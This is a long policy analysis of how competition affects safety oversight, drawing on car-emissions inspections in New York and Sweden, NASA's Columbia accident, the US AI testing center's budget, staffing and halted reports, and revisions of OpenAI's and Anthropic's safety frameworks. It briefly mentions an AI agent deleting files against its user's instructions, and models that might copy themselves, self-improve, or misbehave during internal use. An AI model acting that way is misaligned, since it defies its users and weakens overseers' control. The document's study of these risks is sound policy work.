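Airlines and reactor owners cannot choose their regulator, but drivers in New York State can choose who tests their car's emissions. The state licenses thousands of private garages, dealers and gas stations to run the test under strict procedures, and sets the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations can't compete on price, so they have to attract drivers in other ways, and most drivers want their car to pass.

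Stations earn more from repairs than from inspections. Repairs on one popular SUV can cost more than $2,200 a year, and a station that fails a car risks losing that business. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

They then examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. For each station, they counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They checked whether cars passed more often at stations with more competitors nearby, after allowing for make, model, age, mileage and neighborhood.

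Each additional nearby station raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, that means roughly one in every hundred cars that should fail gets through. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until there were about six.

Crowded neighborhoods differ from quiet ones in many ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for groups of cars and stations that competition should affect differently.

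| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby station (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000, whose tests are easier to manipulate | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |

Competition raised pass rates only for older cars because cheating was easier on them. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but doing so also resets several indicators that show whether the car has driven far enough for a valid test. Federal guidelines let cars from before 2001 pass with two of these indicators unset, but newer cars with only one. Older cars also fail more often, so part of the gap between older and newer cars may reflect that inspectors had more failures to overlook.

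Another 442 stations tested only the vehicles of their own organizations, such as police departments, universities and utilities. They had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. They were also stricter, passing cars about 4 percentage points less often than public stations with no close rival. Fleet vehicles may get harder use than private cars, which could explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that an organization inspecting its own equipment need not be lenient if it also has to use that equipment.

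Competition explains only part of the leniency in vehicle testing. Bennett and colleagues cited studies from California, Mexico and New York estimating that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Those figures are far larger than the one to three cars in a hundred that an extra rival adds, though they aren't directly comparable because the studies covered an older tailpipe test that is easier to cheat. Stricter rules did not solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

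Sweden tried to prevent these problems when it opened car inspections to competition. Until July 2010, a partly state-owned monopoly carried out every mandatory inspection. Parliament then let private companies in and expected traffic safety and environmental standards to stay high, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021). Deregulating governments now make the same kind of promise about AI. Inspection companies could set their own prices, but they needed official accreditation, and the Swedish Transport Agency supervised them. The rules also barred them from doing repairs or any other business, which removed the main temptation that New York garages face.

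Competition still made inspectors more lenient. *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (Habte, 2018) includes a study, written with Håkan Holm, of 22.5 million inspections between 2010 and 2015. Habte and Holm followed individual stations as the number of competitors changed. Because new stations may open in places where cars are already more likely to pass, they also used changes in local population to predict how many competitors a station would face. One more competitor raised a typical station's pass rate by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points. That is several times the New York figure, though the two studies defined local markets differently.

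Both studies inferred leniency from pass rates, without observing any inspector break the rules. Pass rates could also rise for an innocent reason, such as better repairs before the test. The New York results for older cars and fleet stations make that explanation hard to believe there, but the Swedish study has no equivalent check. Competition did bring Swedish drivers benefits they would notice, including longer opening hours and shorter trips to a station, whereas a thorough inspection mostly protects other people.

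### The space shuttle: a safety office under a deadline

NASA's safety staff eroded inside one organization, as an AI company's would. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traced this erosion through the years before the shuttle Columbia broke up. Over about a decade, the shuttle program lost roughly 40% of its purchasing power, while NASA's budget as a whole lost 13%. The International Space Station was running over budget, and in 1994 the White House budget office insisted that NASA cover the overruns with money from human space flight, where the shuttle was the only other large program. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

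The shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 people in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, a drop of 42%. The number of NASA's own employees on the program fell faster, by 55%, from 3,781 to 1,718. These employees were in a position to check the contractors' work, and NASA also outsourced some of the safety oversight. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency for most of this period, denied that he was trading safety for efficiency. In 1994 he called warnings that budget cuts would affect shuttle safety "a bunch of crap".

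The commission that investigated the Challenger accident recommended that NASA create an independent headquarters office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. Each space flight center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director, who was also responsible for getting the center's work done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better.

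NASA had tied the shuttle's schedule to the space station's, so every late launch held up the station's construction. Before the accident, managers were under intense pressure to deliver a station component called Node 2 by a date the board considered artificial. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told PBS that over the years the program had reorganized itself in ways that emphasized cost and schedule.

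NASA had no competitor that would launch first if it waited, so its history is not evidence that rivalry erodes safety work. The board traced NASA's money troubles partly to the end of the Cold War, because competition with the Soviet Union had justified generous budgets. NASA received almost 4% of federal spending during the race to the moon, compared with 1% or less in later decades. A race can bring in money for careful engineering, but it does not guarantee safety. A fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test in 1967.

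The lesson for AI concerns deadlines and reporting lines. A safety engineer's objection immediately threatens the launch date, whether that date was set by a rival or by a construction schedule. An AI company's safety team would be in much the same position as the shuttle's if it reported to the executive in charge of the launch. The account of budget cuts fits a government testing center better than a well-funded company, and it supports the view that budget cuts are to blame for weakened safety work.

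### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

The worst results came from markets in which the inspected party chose the inspector. Fleet stations in New York depended entirely on the organizations whose vehicles they tested, but they didn't respond to competition because nobody could take those vehicles elsewhere, so payment alone was not the problem. Sweden's reform shows that barring inspectors from selling other services is not enough if customers can still leave. Frontier developers mostly decide which outsiders may test their models before release and on what terms, so commercial auditors would face similar pressure unless someone other than the developer assigned them.

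Hidden failures were another common feature of the bad cases. A plane crash is public within hours, and a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly leaves a record. But when an inspector passes a car that should have failed its emissions test, nobody will trace the small amount of extra pollution back to the inspector. The shuttle's failures were visible but rare. It flew 87 successful missions between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia. A run that long would happen about 17% of the time if each flight had a 2% chance of disaster, and about 42% of the time if the chance were 1%. NASA's good record was therefore weak evidence that its safety work was still effective.

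AI resembles the shuttle and the garages more than the airlines in this respect. A long series of releases without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the chance of one, and outsiders can't easily tell a hurried test from a thorough one. Even for airlines, which averaged 1.3 accidents each per year in Rose's sample, three decades of data were barely enough to detect the effect of profits on accidents. Nobody has a comparable count of AI disasters, so anyone looking for erosion has to examine the safety work itself.

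Nuclear owners had a strong reason to be careful because a breakdown quickly cost them money. Many of the faults that could contribute to a serious accident are also likely to cause an ordinary shutdown, so an owner who wants to keep selling electricity has to fix them. Some AI faults also cost developers money. An agent that deletes files after its user told it not to will lose customers, and the same disregard for instructions could be much more dangerous in a stronger model. But a model's ability to help design a pathogen causes its paying customers no trouble, so there a developer's incentives look more like a garage's than a reactor owner's. Liability only partly makes up for this, and Hausman regards its limits as a reason even nuclear plants will always need strict safety regulation.

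New York State conducted nearly 7,000 audits of car inspection stations in 2010, at least one per station, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Competition between stations still raised pass rates for older cars. A test that was harder to cheat appears to have removed this effect for newer cars. A government that wants AI testing to survive competition may therefore get more from tests that are hard to game than from frequent checks on whether companies did the paperwork.

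The power to stop an unsafe operator is the hardest thing to transfer from these industries to AI. The FAA can ground an airline and the nuclear regulator can close a plant, whereas the US testing center works with AI developers through voluntary agreements. The good results from nuclear power and large airlines therefore come from industries with stronger government enforcement than American AI has, and they are weak evidence of what happens when competition grows while the government's safety staff shrinks. The nearest precedent is in Rose's airline data, which show no rise in accident risk after Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, three years after deregulation. But the FAA made up for the missing staff by limiting flights at the busiest airports while it trained replacements. A government trying to win an AI race would be reluctant to slow the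 industry down in this way.

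## The US government's AI testing center: political message, money, staff and output

In his first major policy speech in office, at the Paris AI summit on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Eight days later, reporters learned that NIST was preparing to fire hundreds of employees. NIST's budgets and staffing figures, and the output of its AI testing center, partly support and partly contradict the idea that Vance's message caused all of the center's later problems.

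### What Vance said about safety

Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said the AI future would instead be won by building, from power plants to chip factories, according to Roll Call's transcript. He did not mention NIST or its AI Safety Institute, and he did not propose to stop testing models.

His main argument against safety rules was that the most aggressive demands for regulation very often come from companies that already have an advantage in the market. He said governments should therefore ask whether a proposed safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. This worry is reasonable, because the cost of complying with a rule often depends little on a company's size. A testing requirement that costs $20 million a year would be a negligible expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it would bankrupt a startup with $10 million. The argument applies to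 compulsory rules, though. A public office that tests models at the government's expense, under agreements that developers can decline, puts very little burden on a startup.

Near the end, Vance said his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". But "focus matters", he said, and for now the focus had to be on opportunity. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse.

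Supporters liked the change of emphasis. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) quoted the qualification and praised Vance for challenging Europe's "regressive overemphasis on AI safety". Hodges was then acting head of technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". The R Street Institute complained that anti-innovation groups had used earlier summits to try to slow or pause AI development.

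Others at the summit emphasized safety more. Adamson and Madhani reported that more than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for safe and trustworthy AI, but the United States did not. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI has to be safe but also promised to cut red tape. By June 2026, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued that the administration's gutting of agencies and contradictory impulses on regulation undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI risks.

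The speech alone doesn't show who was right, because a government that says "focus matters" might fund a small, capable testing office or leave it short of money and staff.

### Planned firings and actual losses

Axios' *Scoop* reported in February 2025 that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, and described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted". The planned cuts included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the program that subsidized American chip factories. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but that officials had not yet decided how many would lose their jobs.

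The institute's leader had left that month and its staff had not taken part in the Paris summit, both further reasons for pessimism. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that the Biden administration had been recruiting AI specialists across the government and had reported hiring 250 by October 2024. The planned firings of probationary staff threatened that effort.

On March 3 the Commerce Department fired 73 probationary employees at NIST, about one in seven of the number planned. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the chip offices, and none were technical staff. The firings had seemed likely to end the institute, but they largely missed the people who test models. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that a telecommunications trade group had raised concerns about the cuts and that several technology groups had also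 commented.

NIST lost far more people through departures that attracted less attention. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office, through resignations, voluntary departure programs and other measures. That is about a fifth of the roughly 3,400 people who worked there in February 2025. The Information Technology Laboratory, which handles NIST's computing standards and tests, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left.

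This looks like the structural deregulation that Freeman and Jacobs described, because the capacity to do the work shrank even though no rule changed. Voluntary departures may also do disproportionate damage, because the people who can most easily find another job are often the ones an agency most needs.

Output can improve even when staff leave, however. The laboratory helps check the encryption in products that the US government buys. David Hawes, who manages that program, told a federal advisory board on information security and privacy that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. Automation can now do some of the work of junior employees, who used to read hundreds of pages of documents for each product. Hawes said the progress had come "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be shorter if they had stayed.

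NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 81 positions for AI in 2025 and 93 in 2026. Every other laboratory program lost positions over the same period, and the total fell from 2,675 to 2,450. The AI program had fewer staff than positions, with the equivalent of only 67 full-time employees in 2025. The figures also cover all of NIST's AI work, not just the testing center. Still, they are evidence against the idea that the administration singled out AI for cuts.

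### The budget, with and without earmarks

NIST's total budget is a misleading measure of its laboratories' funding. Congress gave NIST $1.847 billion for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but $663 million of that was for earmarks, one-time projects chosen by lawmakers. Without earmarks, the laboratory programs received $844 million, about $13 million less than the year before. The director of the Information Technology Laboratory told the same advisory board that these were "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen.

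The administration had wanted less for 2026, but how much less is unclear. Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, wrote that Congress had rejected proposed cuts of 43%. The article, on the website of a company that sells grant-writing software, also put the final budget only 21% above the administration's proposal. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the safest conclusion is that Congress provided more than the White House requested.

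For 2027, the administration requested $854 million for all of NIST, which is 54% less than the 2026 total, or 28% less if earmarks are excluded from that total. More than half of the remaining cut would come from ending federal funding for a program that helps smaller manufacturers. AI was the only program that would grow.

| NIST laboratory funding, without earmarks ($ million) | 2025 | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
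|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratory programs | 857 | 844 | 729 |
| Artificial intelligence | 51 | 56 | 73 |
| Quantum science | 62 | 90 | 62 |
| Biotechnology | 41 | 57 | 38 |

The whole AI increase would go to the testing center, raising its budget from $11 million to $27 million and adding 34 positions, including specialists in offensive hacking. Of the new money, $11 million would fund rapid tests of American and foreign models for vulnerabilities and national security threats, and $5 million would fund research and the publishing of evaluations. NIST set a target of 8 published reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without the increase, it expected to publish 4 or 5 a year.

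NIST justified the request partly by appealing to America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", using the race as an argument for more testing. The optimistic reading of competition predicts this, and the request is some of the best evidence for that reading in the center's history. But it was only a request, and in November 2026, after the 2027 fiscal year had begun, ABC News still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

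NIST also had trouble spending the AI money it already had. In 2025 it committed $38 million of its $51 million for AI, or about 75%, while its quantum and biotechnology programs each committed about 97%. NIST planned to commit $70 million to AI in 2026, which suggests that most of the leftover money carried over. Slow hiring or delayed contracts could explain the gap without any hostility to AI testing. But a year's delay makes the money less useful, because developers release new models every few months.

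### Britain also changed the name, but has more money

Britain's institute dropped the word "safety" from its name four months before the American one did, and both narrowed their missions toward security. The two institutes did not both decline afterward, so dropping the word is not a reliable sign of decline.

ABC News reported that the American center receives about one-eighth as much money as its British counterpart, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The $27 million requested for 2027 would be about a third of that. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because other parts of the US government also work on AI testing and standards. But even NIST's entire AI program, at $56 million, has a smaller budget than the British institute.

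Competitive pressure can explain this difference. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government has more to lose if testing slows them down, and Britain can be more careful at less risk. Political differences explain it equally well, since the British government wanted to keep a large institute and did. We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing only two countries. The comparison does show that a government can narrow an institute's mission to security and still fund it properly, so the small American budget is a choice.

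### Directors who did not last

Freeman and Jacobs listed reliance on temporary leaders as a sign of structural deregulation, and the center has had many such leaders. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted reports that officials pushed him out after four days. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) described this more gently as a change of plan.

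Chris Fall then took over and resigned three months later. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also took charge of the center. In November he was still doing both jobs.

The official explanation may be true, and it makes Fall's departure look less like a protest or a purge, but it offers little reassurance about the center. If Fall's post was always temporary, the administration put a caretaker in charge of its main AI testing office just as the office was taking on more work. A caretaker is also poorly placed to win disputes with other parts of the government, and the center lost one that June.

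### Testing expanded, then the reports stopped

The center did a good deal of work before then. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found security weaknesses. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Almeida said its three parts were industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on how agents should get authorization to act. On May 1 the center published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The center had kept testing, although observers had expected a turn from safety toward acceleration, according to Axios.

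Its access to American models improved too. NIST (2026) announced new testing agreements with developers on May 5 and said that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to help plan a cyberattack, which would keep testers from learning what it could do for someone who got around them. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where specialists from other agencies can use knowledge that they could not share with a company. The center therefore had better access in May 2026 than its budget would suggest, although developers could still decline to take part.

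On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed up to 90 days. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's story, the instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. One such model was Mythos, which Anthropic had first given only to selected organizations to look for security flaws. The center was expected to keep testing models internally.

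The center could withhold the details that are too dangerous to publish and still release its general findings. A pause on all reports also covers those that would help nobody build a weapon.

In a letter published on June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers, and that the DeepSeek evaluations had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Like NIST in its budget request, Budd used competition with China as a reason to keep the center's work going. However, both evaluations he cited were of Chinese models, and support that rests on exposing a rival's weaknesses may not extend to reports that embarrass an American company.

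The center had not resumed publishing by November, ABC News reported, although members of Congress had begun asking why in August. Five months, unlike a pause of a few weeks during a reorganization, is long enough for the center to fail the publication test, whatever the quality of its private work. Yet that same spring the administration had asked Congress for money to double the number of published reports.

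Executive Order 14409 created new testing work but did not give the center the leading role. According to Budd's letter, the order directed the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. Those agencies would also decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers. The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a small standards office does, so this could produce better tests. The arrangement also moves the most sensitive judgments to agencies used to working in secret. In October, Reuters still described the center as having a role in testing models before deployment.

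### Closer to the White House

The center's independence weakened next. The October plan would move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters, citing the news site The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

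Cairncross, to whom senior staff would answer, was also one of the officials who had told the center in June to stop publishing. He may have had sound security reasons, and the order doesn't prove that he would suppress a finding. But the arrangement would give him a say over the center's work and what anyone else learns about it.

Those who see an advantage in the move reasonably expect it to bring the center prominence and perhaps more money. An office with $10 million and an acting director can easily lose a dispute with the Treasury or the NSA. If its leaders work alongside the president's advisers, they can bring an alarming result to people with the power to act on it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, according to the report that Reuters relayed, so the move was not simply a White House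 takeover.

The new reporting line directly reduces the center's independence, while the benefits are still only possible. Publishing the center's reports would have offset some of this loss, because outsiders could have compared them with findings by developers and independent researchers. Now that the reports are gone, an evaluator could soften a conclusion to please the White House without leaving any public evidence.

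It is hardest to say whether the center ever changes a release decision. It has no power to block a model. NIST described its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", which suggests that testers tell a developer about a weakness and the developer may fix it. If the developer fixes a dangerous flaw before launch, the center has done its job even if the launch date stays the same. But the developer could also ignore the warning, and without published reports outsiders can't tell which happened.

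### What caused the losses

No single cause explains the center's condition in late 2026. It had better access to models than a year earlier and had kept its small budget, but it had no permanent director, less independence and no current public reports.

Government-wide cuts best explain the loss of staff at NIST. The firings of early 2025 targeted people on probation, whatever they worked on. AIP (2025), the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics, reported that the White House had told agency heads to plan large layoffs. AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) reported that judges in California and Maryland had ordered agencies, including the Department of Energy and the U.S. Geological Survey, to offer fired probationary workers their jobs back. Neither of those two agencies has much to do with AI regulation. AI positions at NIST also increased, though they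 should have been among the first cut if concern about the AI race had driven the firings.

Vance's Paris speech came eight days before the news of the NIST firings, but the timing is weak evidence that the speech led to them. NIST would probably have lost most of the same people without it. The speech could have done damage that doesn't appear in budget tables, for example by discouraging engineers from leaving companies to test models for the government. The unfilled AI positions of 2025 are consistent with that, but a hiring freeze would have had the same effect.

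Rivalry between offices better explains what happened to the center's publications and independence. The Journal called Executive Order 14409 a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross, and its sources said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A government united against AI testing would have had little reason to request 34 more positions at the center or create a second testing program. It seems more likely that several offices wanted control of the work once models such as Mythos had made it important. If so, the center's publications and independence suffered partly because testing had become more valuable to the government.

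Party politics and disputes with particular companies may also have mattered. Earlier in 2026 the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose. Burns's years at Anthropic probably counted against him in April, though this is a guess about officials' motives.

Supporters who call the change a course correction can point to a fairly good record up to May 2026. Within the center's narrower mission, NIST signed more agreements, obtained deeper access and asked for more money. The months since June are much harder to defend on those grounds, because a center that concentrates on demonstrable risks should be able to produce evidence of some.

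The case that competitive pressure eroded the center's work is strongest if that pressure includes the wish to keep powerful capabilities from rivals. Fear of what China or criminals might do with a model may plausibly explain why tests moved into classified settings and public reports ended. On that view, competition made the center less open but did not reduce its budget. The evidence is weak for the simpler claim that the government starved safety testing of resources so that companies could move faster. The center never had the power to delay a release, so weakening it would have saved developers little time. Developers' own safety rules can delay a launch, so the pressure to save time affects those rules much more directly.

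## How companies rewrote their safety commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organization. The early frameworks mostly concerned models that did not exist yet. A promise to add safeguards or stop requires little of a company until a model gets close to the threshold that triggers it.

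Models have since got close, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks. OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a rival is careless. Anthropic widened a similar clause and later withdrew its pledge to pause. Both companies also made some rules stricter.

### OpenAI replaced scores with judgments

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, the company would score each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

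The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model reaches Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

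OpenAI had a good reason to drop the second score. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions on a bioweapons test, but only 5% after OpenAI trains it to refuse them. The model looks safe at 5%, but anyone who gets around the refusals can still get answers to 70% of the questions. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to assess how well each safeguard works, for example by paying experts to try to defeat it.

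This approach gives OpenAI more discretion. Its leaders appoint a Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept the remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the group, although the board can overrule them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on LessWrong, praised the new version for being clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and for paying attention to models that might misbehave while the company uses them internally. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked.

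OpenAI also changed which dangers the framework covers. Tracked categories have thresholds and required safeguards, while research categories mostly call for further study.

| Area covered in 2023 | Treatment since April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category |
| Autonomy: improving AI systems | Tracked, as AI self-improvement |
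| Autonomy: acting alone for long periods, or copying itself | Research categories |
| Persuasion | Removed from the framework |

The nuclear change is easy to defend. Building a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials and classified knowledge, and OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside classified settings. The company still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons.

OpenAI argued that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he pointed to the 2023 definition of a Critical level of persuasion, which described content that could move almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. A model with that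 ability could plausibly cause severe harm by any definition, so OpenAI's argument works better for today's propaganda than for the extreme case the old threshold covered.

In May 2026, OpenAI brought back a related category in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's risk tiers include one for harmful manipulation.

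The 2025 version also changed how OpenAI tests its models. Every model the framework covers now goes through automated tests, which the company calls scalable evaluations. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, OpenAI follows up with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities. OpenAI said it made the change because it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It also gave lower priority to safety drills and said it would test its safeguards continuously instead.

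Competition may not be the reason for faster releases, since better training methods also produce models more quickly. Automation can make testing better as well as cheaper. Still, the standard tests became routine while the open-ended search became discretionary, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that time pressure would reduce the open-ended search.

### A clause about careless rivals

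OpenAI's competitor clause applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets four conditions. OpenAI would have to:

1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed;
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
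3. judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In the framework, OpenAI also promises to share information that supports the last claim and says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom.

The public acknowledgment matters most, because it would prevent OpenAI from relaxing its rules quietly. The third condition is weaker than it looks, since it gets easier to meet as the rival gets more careless. Suppose a rival's model answers every question about making a pathogen, and OpenAI's model is equally capable but blocks 95% of them. OpenAI could cut that to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, without adding much to the overall risk, because anyone its model refuses can already ask the rival's. As in the three-company example, the least careful developer would determine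 how far the others could weaken their safeguards.

The clause allows much less if OpenAI's model is more capable than its competitor's. In that case, the model's safeguards block help that nobody else offers, so weakening them would increase the overall risk. A leading company that applied the third condition honestly could seldom use the clause for its best models.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it has to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes rivals' models and the safeguards on them. The four conditions apply to changes in OpenAI's requirements, not to this ordinary judgment. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because rivals had already raised the baseline risk, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would then have to announce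 anything.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, which it could do only with a public statement. In its accounts of Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level, the company describes requirements that were getting stricter and does not cite carelessness by any rival.

### What "halt" meant when a model reached the line

For Critical models, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not contain such a standard, because OpenAI had no Critical models then and expected to update the document before it had one.

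On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training and said the largest planned run was still on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. It also said that Astra's safeguards were now sufficient for release and that the company had restarted the large run on August 28.

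OpenAI can argue that it followed its rule, which required a halt only until the company had specified the safeguards. It announced new controls on the same day as its first finding about Astra, and that finding was provisional until September. But OpenAI had not published a Critical standard in its framework beforehand, so outsiders could not compare the controls with a requirement written before the model existed. The company wrote the requirements and judged that it had met them within about a month, while preparing to release the model.

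OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said that work on a framework was continuing. The post proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as in aviation or nuclear power. In September the proposal was still an aspiration, with some early guidelines. If OpenAI makes it a requirement, its framework will cover training much more thoroughly than the 2025 version did.

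### Anthropic's pledge and its footnote

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

The policy was best known for Anthropic's pledge to pause development and deployment of any model that was about to reach the next level before the required safeguards were ready. The company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

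Under the first version of its safety commitments, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI itself could help prevent it. A competitor that simply had poor safeguards would not have qualified.

The second version, which took effect in October 2024, made the exception far broader, a change that Williams and Freund found in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it promised to press the US government to regulate the risk. Many people nevertheless went on treating the pledge as firm.

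Anthropic made other changes as particular requirements came due, and it keeps a public log of them (Anthropic, 2026). In the first year, it completed one round of tests three days late, and the next version of its commitments extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The company said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That is plausible, though a much shorter extension would have covered a three-day delay.

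In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which until then had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An expert employee who stole a model's files for money, without government backing, would therefore fall outside the standard. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time the same month.

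Neither edit removed much of what the policy required, and meeting the ASL-3 standard took substantial work. To block help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. Some rivals later introduced similar ones. Anthropic also made parts of the policy stricter. In March 2025, for example, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-resourced government develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

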